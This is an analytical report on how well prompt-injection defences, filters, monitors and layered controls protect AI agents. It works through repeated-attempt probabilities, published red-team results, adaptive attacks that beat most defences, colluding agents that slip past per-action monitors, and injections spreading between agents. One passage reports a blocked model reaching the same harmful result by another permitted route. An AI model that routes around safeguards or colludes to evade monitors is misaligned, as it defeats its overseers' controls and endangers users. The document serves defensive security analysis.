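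The harm from displacement also depends on how often the substitute attack works. A hostile web page does nothing unless the assistant opens it. If each page has a one in ten chance of being opened, and all 54 blocked senders put up a page, they cause only 5.4 units of extra loss and the filter still prevents 48.6. The company could ignore most of the displacement even though every blocked sender had moved. For the same reason, restricting which pages the assistant can read would make the email filter more valuable, even though the restriction stops no emails.

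To move to what is not covered, attackers must also be able to tell what is covered. The company can announce that it screens what its assistant reads without saying which channels it screens. The American experience with Lojack suggests that this is better than advertising the covered ones, as Ford did. Saying nothing at all would give up any deterrence. But secrecy is harder to keep in software than in cars. If the company bought its assistant and filter from a vendor, an attacker can buy the same products and find the gaps without the company ever seeing the failed attempts.

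## Whether attackers can keep trying and defenders can keep repairing

The filter on the company's assistant stops 90% of hostile emails, but an attacker whose email is blocked can write another, and only one has to get through. How well the filter protects a secret depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and on whether the company finds and repairs weaknesses faster than attackers find them.

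### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that attempts don't affect one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each hostile email to the company's assistant has a 10% chance of getting past the filter. By this formula, a sender has a 65% chance of success within 10 emails and a 90% chance within 22.

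The formula also shows how a control's value depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose a better model, without any filter, obeys one hostile email in ten. A filter that stops nine in ten of those emails lowers the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 1%. If one success exposes the secret, the filter has these effects:

| Attempts | Chance of a leak without filter | Chance of a leak with filter | Risk removed |
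|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The filter reduces the risk from someone who tries once in proportion to its block rate, but it provides almost no protection against someone who tries 1,000 times.

### Why models hold out longer than the formula predicts

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt, but published tests show that it varies. In 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, attacked Claude Opus 4.5 with prompt injections that had already worked against several models. The attacks came from a contest with thousands of expert participants, according to the system card, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates.

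| Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is close at 10 attempts but far off at 100. The 4.7% is an average over many cases, some much easier to break than others. Attackers succeed early in the easy cases, so most of their later attempts go into the harder ones.

The published figures don't show whether the remaining cases are impossible to break or only difficult, because both possibilities fit all three measurements. If 37% of the cases never break and each attempt on the others succeeds 7.5% of the time, attackers break 4.7% of the cases after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100. The rates are almost the same if attempts succeed 7.8% of the time in 60% of the cases and once in 1,250 attempts in the other 40%. After 1,000 attempts, however, attackers would have broken 63% of the cases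 in the first example and 82% in the second.

Weaknesses can be very concentrated. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes 2,800 attempts to hijack the model while it operated a computer through the screen, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All the successes were in one scenario, whereas attackers would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios if every attempt had been equally likely to work. A developer who fixed the model's weakness in that one scenario would have stopped every successful attack in the test.

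The formula works better when successes are rare and attempts are few. Anthropic now reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which allows up to 15 attempts and isn't comparable with the one used for Opus 4.5. On the newer benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, while the formula predicts 3.0% for 15. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September 2026 card gives rates of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The card also reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, from which the formula predicts 0.7% for 10 attempts and 1.05% for 15. These predictions match the reported rates almost exactly, but 15 attempts are too few to show whether or where the curve would flatten.

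These low rates also depend on which attacks Gray Swan used. Between the two cards, it added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The later test also let an older model answer some requests, as Anthropic's products do. Anthropic includes only models that contestants hadn't targeted, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better against it. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is the rate for someone who reuses attacks written for other models, and an attacker who had studied Fable 5.1 would probably do better.

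### What safeguards achieve over 200 attempts

Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to exploit their weaknesses. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The cards compare results with and without extra safeguards, such as classifiers that inspect what an agent reads before the agent acts on it. The rows below come from different tests, so results can be compared only within a row.

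| Model and task | Success per attempt, no safeguards | Success per attempt, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, operating a computer | 14.2% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Opus 4.5, operating a computer | 0.71% | 0.32% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 0.39% | 67.5% | 27.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.9% | 18.2% | 100% | 100% |

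In the bottom row, safeguards reduced successful attempts by 80%, but the attacker still broke every scenario. Safeguards offer little protection when each attempt still has an 18% chance of success and the attacker can make 200. The safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 also reduced the success rate per attempt, but the number of broken scenarios rose slightly, probably by chance. For Opus 4.5, safeguards roughly halved both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken. Even without safeguards, attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded so rarely that 200 of them often failed to break a scenario.

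A model's vulnerability also depends on the kind of work it is doing. VentureBeat reports that every attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 200 attempts raised the rate to 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, removing about a quarter of the risk from a persistent attacker.

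The two rows for Opus 5 differ because Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the success rate from 2.68% to 90.9%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. Real attackers seldom know so much about their target, so their success rate is probably lower than 90.9%, but the test doesn't measure how much lower.

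OpenAI has published less about how its models hold up against repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat, its card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks and no figures for repeated attempts. A company can't tell from that score whether an attacker who keeps trying would succeed 5% or 60% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for injections typed into the chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

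Attacks may still be possible even when none succeed in testing. Anthropic gave attackers ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 used a web browser with its strongest safeguards, and none succeeded. The Decoder covered the result under the hopeful title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, a success rate above about 0.23% is unlikely. If successes cluster in a few scenarios, as they did when Opus 5 operated a computer, 129 is the better sample size, and up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same point about the company's alignment tests, warning that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

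### Attackers who learn from failure

Repeated attempts can also be more dangerous than the formula suggests, because an attacker may learn from each failure. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, gives some idea of how much this matters. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. The researchers found similar weaknesses in every type of defence they tested.

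| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Change the prompt | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds wording chosen by computer search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a classifier | Over 90% |
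| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether incoming text distracts a model from a secret test task. The attackers bypassed it in every case. The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence was evaluated on the test its designers had used or a similar one. The rates also measure success after a long search, so they are more comparable to the results above for 200 attempts than to those for one attempt.

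MELON is the only case that shows how much secrecy helped. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one who knew how it worked. Hiding the design had a real benefit, but a company could not rely on it for long.

Testing a defence only with automated attacks can make it look stronger than it is. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds took part and one success by any of them counted. Their combined result is a fair estimate of what a popular product will face, but it overstates the threat from one person.

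Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Co-author Schulhoff's verdict on the industry is harsher.

### Making attempts costly

The attackers in these tests lost nothing when they failed. Outside a test, a company can limit the number of attempts or punish failed ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but a 10% chance if a limit stops them after 10. The limit has to apply to each person, not each account, because otherwise someone with ten accounts can make ten times as many attempts.

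Bans can have a larger effect. Suppose that after each failure the company notices and bans the attacker with probability *q*. Each attempt then ends the contest in the attacker's favour with probability *p*, or in the company's with probability (1 − *p*) × *q*. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of success before a ban is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and nobody gets banned, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. If the company notices one failed attempt in ten and bans the attacker, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding drops to about 9%. If it notices half of them, the chance drops to about 2%. Detection that misses most attacks can therefore provide good protection, as long as bans are permanent.

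If banned attackers can open new accounts, bans make an attack more expensive rather than impossible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker loses about ten accounts for every success. At $20 per account, that adds about $200 to the cost, which would discourage petty fraud but not espionage. OpenAI combines its models' refusals and its classifiers with offline detection and disruption of threats, which can raise this cost even after an attack has got past the refusals and classifiers.

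Bans work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections. Someone attempting a jailbreak usually has an account to lose, but a stranger who emails a company's AI assistant may lose only a free email address. The stranger can also spread out the attempts because, as Anthropic points out, one hostile email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that obeys it. If it works on 0.1% of them, the sender can expect one success. No recipient sees more than one attempt, so only a provider that can compare many inboxes could notice the attack's scale.

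The time experts spend is another measure of how hard a system is to attack. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Fable 5.1, and its testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get help with cyberattacks. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across many forbidden tasks. They also failed to get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions they eventually produced one with help from a second, less capable model. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything usable as a weapon.

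The 74 hours are a lower bound on the time this team would need, which could be 80 hours or 8,000. The figure is still more useful than a block rate for estimating which attackers will give up. A bored teenager won't spend two working weeks on a jailbreak, but a criminal group might, and it could then use or sell the method many times until Anthropic found and blocked it.

### Whether flaws are few or endless

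Defenders can also learn from attacks by repairing each weakness they find. How much safer this makes a system depends on how many weaknesses remain. Fixing one flaw out of ten removes a tenth of an attacker's options, while fixing one out of 10,000 makes almost no difference. In 2014 Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. The security researcher Dan Geer took up the question the same year and proposed that the US government buy flaws and publish them so that everyone could fix them, which makes sense only if flaws are sparse.

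The number of distinct weaknesses in a language model matters more than the number of possible prompts, because a repair usually affects more than one prompt. If thousands of wordings exploit the same weakness, a developer who fixes it defeats all of them. Schulhoff's count of possible prompts therefore doesn't establish that language models are an extreme case of dense flaws, even though nobody could repair a model one prompt at a time. Distinct weaknesses are much harder to count than prompts.

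Developers do repair their systems against whole classes of attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser through its own testing. It responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

### When repair eventually covers everything

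Majumdar and Chavan, whose investment game showed that faster repair can discourage attackers, also proved conditions under which repair finishes the job. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The number of possible attacks, *N*, is finite and doesn't grow.
- In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least a probability *ε* of discovery, whatever has happened before.
- The developer repairs every discovered attack by the next round.
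- Later changes never undo an earlier repair.

Under these assumptions, an attack survives one round with probability at most 1 − *ε*, and *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *ε*)ᵗ. The chance that any of the *N* attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

chance that at least one attack still works ≤ N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

This shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, so the developer is certain to finish eventually. Testing for ln(N ÷ δ) ÷ ε rounds is enough to keep the probability of missing any attack to at most *δ*. With 1,000 attacks, a 1% chance of discovering each one per round and *δ* = 5%, that is ln(20,000) ÷ 0.01, or 991 rounds. At one round a week, that would take 19 years.

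| Rounds | Attacks still working, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 69 | 500 |
| 230 | 99 |
| 459 | 10 |
| 688 | 1 |
| 991 | 0.05 |

Half of the attacks are gone after 69 rounds, and removing the last few takes most of the time. If each attack causes a separate loss and attackers don't switch to another when theirs is blocked, the company gets most of the benefit early. If any one of the attacks would expose the same secret, and an attacker is patient enough to find one that still works, the company gets little protection until the last one is gone.

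Repairs that cover families of similar attacks speed this up. Suppose that each round finds one of the 1,000 attacks at random, including ones already repaired. Fixing them one at a time would take about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to 20 families of 50, and finding any member lets the developer fix its whole family, the average falls to about 72 rounds. Imperfect repairs slow the process without stopping it. In the original example, if each repair worked half the time, twice as many rounds would be enough.

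The assumption that later changes won't undo repairs is often false. Majumdar and Chavan cite research showing that further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, and developers replace their models every few months. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer with extended thinking switched on, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, but for Opus 4.6 the success rate was 78.6%. The newer model may not have been weaker, because Anthropic had promised after the first result to develop stronger attacks. Even so, a success rate of zero for one model did not guarantee the same for the next.

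### When new attacks keep arriving

A fixed list of attacks is also unrealistic for an agent that keeps gaining abilities. A model that can read longer documents is open to attacks that wouldn't fit in shorter ones, and each new tool gives attackers something else to misuse. Majumdar and Chavan extend the theorem to a list that grows without end. The developer will eventually repair each attack on the list, but there may always be others that still work.

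Suppose that new features make 10 more attacks possible each round, and that the developer finds 1% of the working attacks and repairs the flaws they use. When 1,000 attacks work, these repairs stop 10 per round, as many as the new features add, so the total stays near 1,000 however long testing continues. To halve it, the developer would have to find and stop 2% of working attacks each round or add features half as fast.

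In this example, repairs keep the number of weaknesses from growing but never bring it near zero. So a company that keeps adding features can't treat a long record of repairs as evidence that few weaknesses remain.

Testers may also never find some kinds of attack. If they look for one kind less and less often, their total chance of ever finding it may be only a few per cent, even over unlimited time. Reports of real incidents help reveal the attacks that testers miss, but only after someone has been harmed.

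### More attacks in training and a weaker defence

The theorem assumes that testing continues to reach every kind of attack, and automated testing may not. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that generate prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Developers use such programs to collect successful attacks and then train a model to resist them. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

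The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a training method that copies correct actions instead of rewarding good results.

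| Model and training method | Hijacked, RL-Hammer's collection | Hijacked, PISmith's collection | Ordinary tasks finished, RL-Hammer's collection | Ordinary tasks finished, PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49% | 54% |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15% | 16% |

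PISmith's collection was larger for both models, and it gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But there were only 40 tasks, and the two differences for Llama-8B were one task and two tasks, which could easily be chance. The large difference was for Qwen3-4B, with 19 tasks hijacked in one copy and 11 in the other. The copy with 19 also finished more of its ordinary tasks, so part of the difference may come from a general tendency to act. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it usually gives a worse one.

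He and colleagues think the reason is repetition. Once a program finds a trick that works, it earns its reward by reusing it on other tasks. Both programs are supposed to vary their attacks, but they measure variety by wording, so they can satisfy the requirement by rephrasing. In terms of the repair theorem, thousands of successful attacks may belong to just a few families, while the other families remain undiscovered however long the program runs.

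To test this, He and colleagues sorted attacks by the strategy behind them and scored each collection from 0 to 1 on how well its strategies explained unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run. The researchers then built their own program, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy, and it reached about 0.60. These scores depend on a language model's judgement, and according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers haven't compared them with human judgement.

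Training on PIPETTE's more varied attacks, together with a new training method, gave a much stronger defence. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times per task still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 test tasks. The researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks on them had worked against the unprotected model. The trained Qwen3-4B finished 65% of its ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training. Because PIPETTE changed both the attacks and the training method, the improvement can't all be due to variety. The attackers in these tests used a small model, and the researchers expect that attackers with a larger budget could hijack more of the tasks.

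## Whether several partial controls add up

If a patient attacker can get past most single controls, the obvious response is to use several. Engineers call this defence in depth. A system with more than one protection can stay safe when some of them fail. The psychologist James Reason compared the protections to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

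*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes in Reason's model, which represent weaknesses in each layer of defense, open and close at random. That suits medical errors, which nobody plans. But an attacker searches for holes that line up and can reuse them, so the holes may line up far more often than chance would suggest.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual method is to multiply together the shares of attacks that each layer misses, which gives the share that gets through all of them if the layers fail independently.

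### Three layers with a shared weakness

Suppose a company puts three filters in a row and each stops 90% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through (10% × 10% × 10%).

Suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three filters share. Each filter still stops 90% of attacks in a test, because these attacks are half of the 10% it misses. But they pass all three filters, so about 5% of attacks get through, fifty times as many as before. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 5%. Adding one that stops only half of all attacks but doesn't share the weakness would cut it to about 2.5%.

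In between these cases, the result depends on how closely the failures are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the same attacks, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss depends on *ρ*, the correlation between their misses. It is 1% when *ρ* is 0, 5.5% when *ρ* is 0.5 and 10% when *ρ* is 1. The second layer helps unless *ρ* is 1, but when *ρ* is above 0 it helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

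Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for making AI models safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, and in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven general failure modes. The three methods that are cheapest to adopt train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on supervision from a weaker model, and they share almost all of their failure modes. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake agreement with its developers' aims, or if judging an answer proved about as hard as writing one.

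Two other methods overlap much less, with only one of the seven failure modes clearly affecting both. One has models debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other adjusts a model's internal representations directly. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than tests. A developer can use it to decide where to look for shared failures, but not to estimate how common they are.

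### How often similar layers miss the same attacks

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured shared failures among controls that check an agent's actions before they take effect. One control was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them all on the same 560 harmful actions.

| Pair of controls | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
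|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding the second judge halved the misses, but an independent judge would have cut them by 90%. By Yang's measure, the two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. Choosing judges from different companies closed little of this gap.

Language models from different companies may share weaknesses because they learn from much of the same internet text, go through similar training on human feedback and have similar architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.82), and suggests these similarities as reasons. Some of that correlation would appear among any competent forecasters, since a surprising event makes all of them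 wrong in the same direction.

Difficulty could also explain the judges' shared misses, because some harmful actions are hard for any judge to recognise. It accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on the method of calculation, and Yang concludes that the data can't settle the figure. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes the general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on the chosen baseline for independence. A company deciding how far to trust two judges doesn't need to know the cause, because multiplying their miss rates would have predicted only about a fifth of the actual joint misses.

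A layer can also score better on its own without improving the combination. Yang added rules for cloud computing to the original set, and the rules alone then had a fifth fewer misses. But when combined with any three of the four judges, the expanded rules caught nothing that the original rules and those judges had missed.

The good result for rules and judges has limits. On one set of harmful actions, mostly from cloud and software administration, the original rules missed 53%. Adding a layer that misses half of all attacks only halves the number that get through, even if its misses are independent of the other layer's. Yang found no correlation between rules and judges on the main data but could not prove they were independent, and on another team's data their misses were partly correlated. The study also did not test attacks adapted to the controls, and an attacker who knew the rules could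 write an action that matched none of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested controls against jailbreaks with attacks that adapted to the defences. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the attacks broke the combined layers more often than expected from measuring each layer separately. In the main test, one of the seven controls, a classifier, reduced the success rate from 74% to 3% on its own, while five of the other six had no measurable effect. Counting the layers in a stack is therefore a poor way to judge its strength.

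### Layers on one route and controls on several

The miss rates of several controls multiply only when an attack has to pass every control. When controls cover different routes, each one reduces the loss on its own route, and the total loss is the sum of what remains on every route.

The company's assistant in the earlier example receives 60 hostile texts a month by email, 30 through web pages and 10 through shared documents. Suppose the harm is always a leaked file, and the company can afford three independent filters that each stop 90% of the attacks that reach them. It could put the filters on what the assistant reads or on what it sends out.

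| Position of the filters | Loss if senders carry on | Loss if all senders use the weakest channel |
|---|---|---|
| All three on email | 40 | 100 |
| One on each channel | 10 | 10 |
| All three on outgoing messages | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Three layers on email almost eliminate the loss from email, but the other 40 texts don't pass through them. One filter on each channel does better, even though every attack faces only one layer. The filters on outgoing messages do best because all three routes pass through that point. If the filters share the weakness that 5% of attacks exploit, the loss in the last row rises to about 5, which is still the lowest. They would not stop an attack that makes the assistant delete files, because it doesn't need to send anything.

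### What each layer stopped

An attack success rate for a whole system doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks that failed. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) recorded the traffic between agents and their models during 900 attacks delivered as tasks from another agent. The tests combined three agent programs with five Chinese language models. The model refused 50.1% of the attacks, and in another 13.8% it began the harmful task and then stopped. The agent program blocked 9.1%, and the remaining 27.0% succeeded.

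The agent program blocked 82 of the 325 attacks that the model had carried out in full, or 25%. That is only 9.1% of all attacks, because the program had no chance to block the rest. The 25% rate is the one to use when multiplying rates across layers, since a second layer adds only what it stops among attacks that got past the first. A rate measured on easier attacks, which the first layer would have caught anyway, may be much higher.

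The rate was low partly because the model, once blocked, often tried to reach the same result by a means that was still permitted. Blocking worked only when it covered every equivalent means. It apparently did so in one set of tests, where the model complied with every attack and the agent program stopped them all. Another agent program, tested with the same model and the same kind of attack, stopped none.

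Layers can also strengthen each other. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the agent program Hermes, 24% against OpenClaw and 45% against Claude Code. Hermes adds a note warning the model that the outside agent is untrusted. When Han replaced the note with neutral wording for one model and one kind of attack, the attack's success rate in 20 runs rose from zero to 60%. The note doesn't block anything itself, so testing it alone would have shown no benefit.

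These percentages don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. Han chose attacks that would produce a spread of outcomes, and none of the agent programs limited what an authenticated outside agent could ask for.

### Four defences against three threats

A control can also work well against one threat and do nothing about another. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested four defences on teams of agents. In the misuse tests, a user asked for something harmful, while in the coding tests, one compromised agent or a colluding pair tried to sabotage the work.

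| Defence | Misuse in a browser | One compromised agent | Colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 7% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also remembers earlier actions | 9% | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model to handle untrusted content | 9% | 48% | 24% |

The monitor cut the success rate of a single compromised agent by 60 percentage points but did not change the success rate of collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. All the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

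The monitor and the guardian did about equally well against every threat, so using both would leave the same gap against collusion. The security instructions and the monitor complement each other better in principle, but Hagag and colleagues tested each defence separately. They also used fixed attacks, which probably makes the defences look better than they are.

Even so, the monitor could be useful against attackers who switch to collusion. If everyone who would have used one compromised agent switched, their success rate would be 30% rather than 72%. If each success did equal harm, the loss would fall by 58%. Collusion also requires control of two agents, which some attackers won't have.

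Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, find the same gap across a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems: "local protection does not imply path closure". An attack may enter through one agent, persist in shared memory and reach a tool through a second agent. Blocking one of those steps protects the tool only if no other route leads to it, as in Schneier's attack trees. The review also distinguishes containment from recovery, since shutting down a compromised agent doesn't undo what it has already written to shared memory or revoke access rights it has passed on.

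### When one compromised agent infects others

When agents can pass an attack to each other, a control on one agent also protects the agents it would have infected. Let *R* be the average number of others that one compromised agent infects when none has protection. If a share *p* of agents, chosen at random, has protection that always works, only 1 − *p* of the potential victims remain open. Each compromised agent then infects R × (1 − p) others. *Bending the Curve* (2026) applies this rule of thumb to ransomware. The spread shrinks when the product is below 1, which means that coverage has to satisfy

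p > 1 − 1/R

If each compromised agent infects three others, a control must cover more than two-thirds of agents to stop the spread. Covering half of them lowers the average number each compromised agent infects from 3 to 1.5, so ten compromised agents infect 15 more, and those infect about 23. At 70% coverage the average is 0.9, so ten agents infect nine, those nine infect about eight, and the spread eventually ends.

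The total damage follows from the same assumptions. When an outbreak takes hold in a large system, the share *z* of unprotected agents that it eventually reaches satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R(1 − p)z)

The exponential term is an unprotected agent's chance of never receiving the attack from anyone. With 1,000 agents and *R* = 3, the results are:

| Agents covered | Infected by each compromised agent | Total infected | Reduction |
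|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 940 | |
| 25% | 2.25 | 640 | 32% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 291 | 69% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 125 | 87% |
| 70% | 0.9 | Fewer than 10 | 99% |

Here, the benefit is more than proportional to the share of agents protected, at every level of coverage, because each protected agent also shields others. If the protection is imperfect, the company has to cover more agents to stop the spread. For example, it has to cover 74% of its agents instead of 67% if the protection blocks 90% of attempts. If the protection blocks less than two-thirds of attempts, even covering every agent won't stop the spread.

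*R* depends both on how agents communicate and on how well each one resists. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates it as the number of agents that read each message, multiplied by the chance that a reader obeys the message and passes it on. On a forum where everyone reads every post, each new member raises *R*. Even with the most resistant model in that analysis, *R* crosses the threshold once there are more than ten agents. A company could therefore halve *R* by halving the number of agents that read each message, without improving the model.

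Real networks are also uneven, and *Bending the Curve* warns that a few hubs can dominate the outcome. *EpidemIQs* (2025) presents an AI system for epidemic research and includes an example, written by that system, in which *R* is 4. Random protection has to cover 75% of the network, but if the best-connected members are protected instead, covering about 11% is enough. (The example also gives the second figure as 9/50, or 18%, which is still far below 75%.) A company with limited money should therefore start with the agents that many others take input from.

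Testing each group of agents separately can miss an attack that keeps spreading because the groups infect each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups. Each compromised agent in group A infects an average of 0.75 others in group A and 0.40 in group B. Each compromised agent in group B infects an average of 0.45 others in group B and 0.55 in group A. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they have a combined *R* of 1.09, so the attack keeps spreading. Halving the flow from group B to group A would reduce *R* to 0.96, below the threshold of 1 for sustained spread.

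Nobody has measured these values in a real outbreak among a company's agents, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that each deployment needs its own estimate. It also notes that shared causes of failure can shift the threshold. Suppose 70% of agents run the same filter, and one attack in twenty exploits a weakness in it. The other nineteen attacks die out, but the filter provides effectively no coverage against the twentieth, which spreads at the full rate of three.

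### When a neighbour's gap makes protection worth less

Protection works differently when it stops attacks from strangers but not from trusted partners. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this situation for identical organisations, starting with airlines. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags and still receive a bomb in a bag that another airline failed to screen.

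Take a company whose assistant exchanges messages with those of other companies. Without protection it has a probability *p* of a direct break-in, and each unprotected partner has a probability *q* of passing one on. A break-in causes a loss *L*, and a second one adds nothing, for instance because the secret is already out. Protection then helps only if none of the *m* unprotected partners would have caused the loss anyway, so it is worth

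p × (1 − q)ᵐ × L

With *p* = 20%, *q* = 10% and *L* = $1 million, protection is worth $200,000 if all the partners are protected, $118,000 if five are unprotected and $70,000 if ten are unprotected. The value approaches zero as the number of unprotected partners grows.

Suppose eleven such companies all exchange messages and protection costs each one $100,000. Buying it is worthwhile for a company if the other ten have it, but not if none of them does. Kunreuther and Heal found that many such cases have two stable outcomes, one where everyone invests and one where nobody does. In this example, each company pays $100,000 if all invest and expects to lose about $721,000 if none do, yet when none have invested, no company would gain by being the first to buy protection.

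Protecting a few companies can make protection worthwhile for the rest. Once four of the eleven have it, each of the other seven has six unprotected partners, so protection is worth about $106,000 to each of them and they should all buy it. A regulator could therefore protect all eleven by paying for four. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out the conditions under which a few organisations' investment leads the rest to invest when organisations differ from one another. An earlier version of the analysis (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) recommends regulation, taxes or coordination through industry associations to get organisations to invest.

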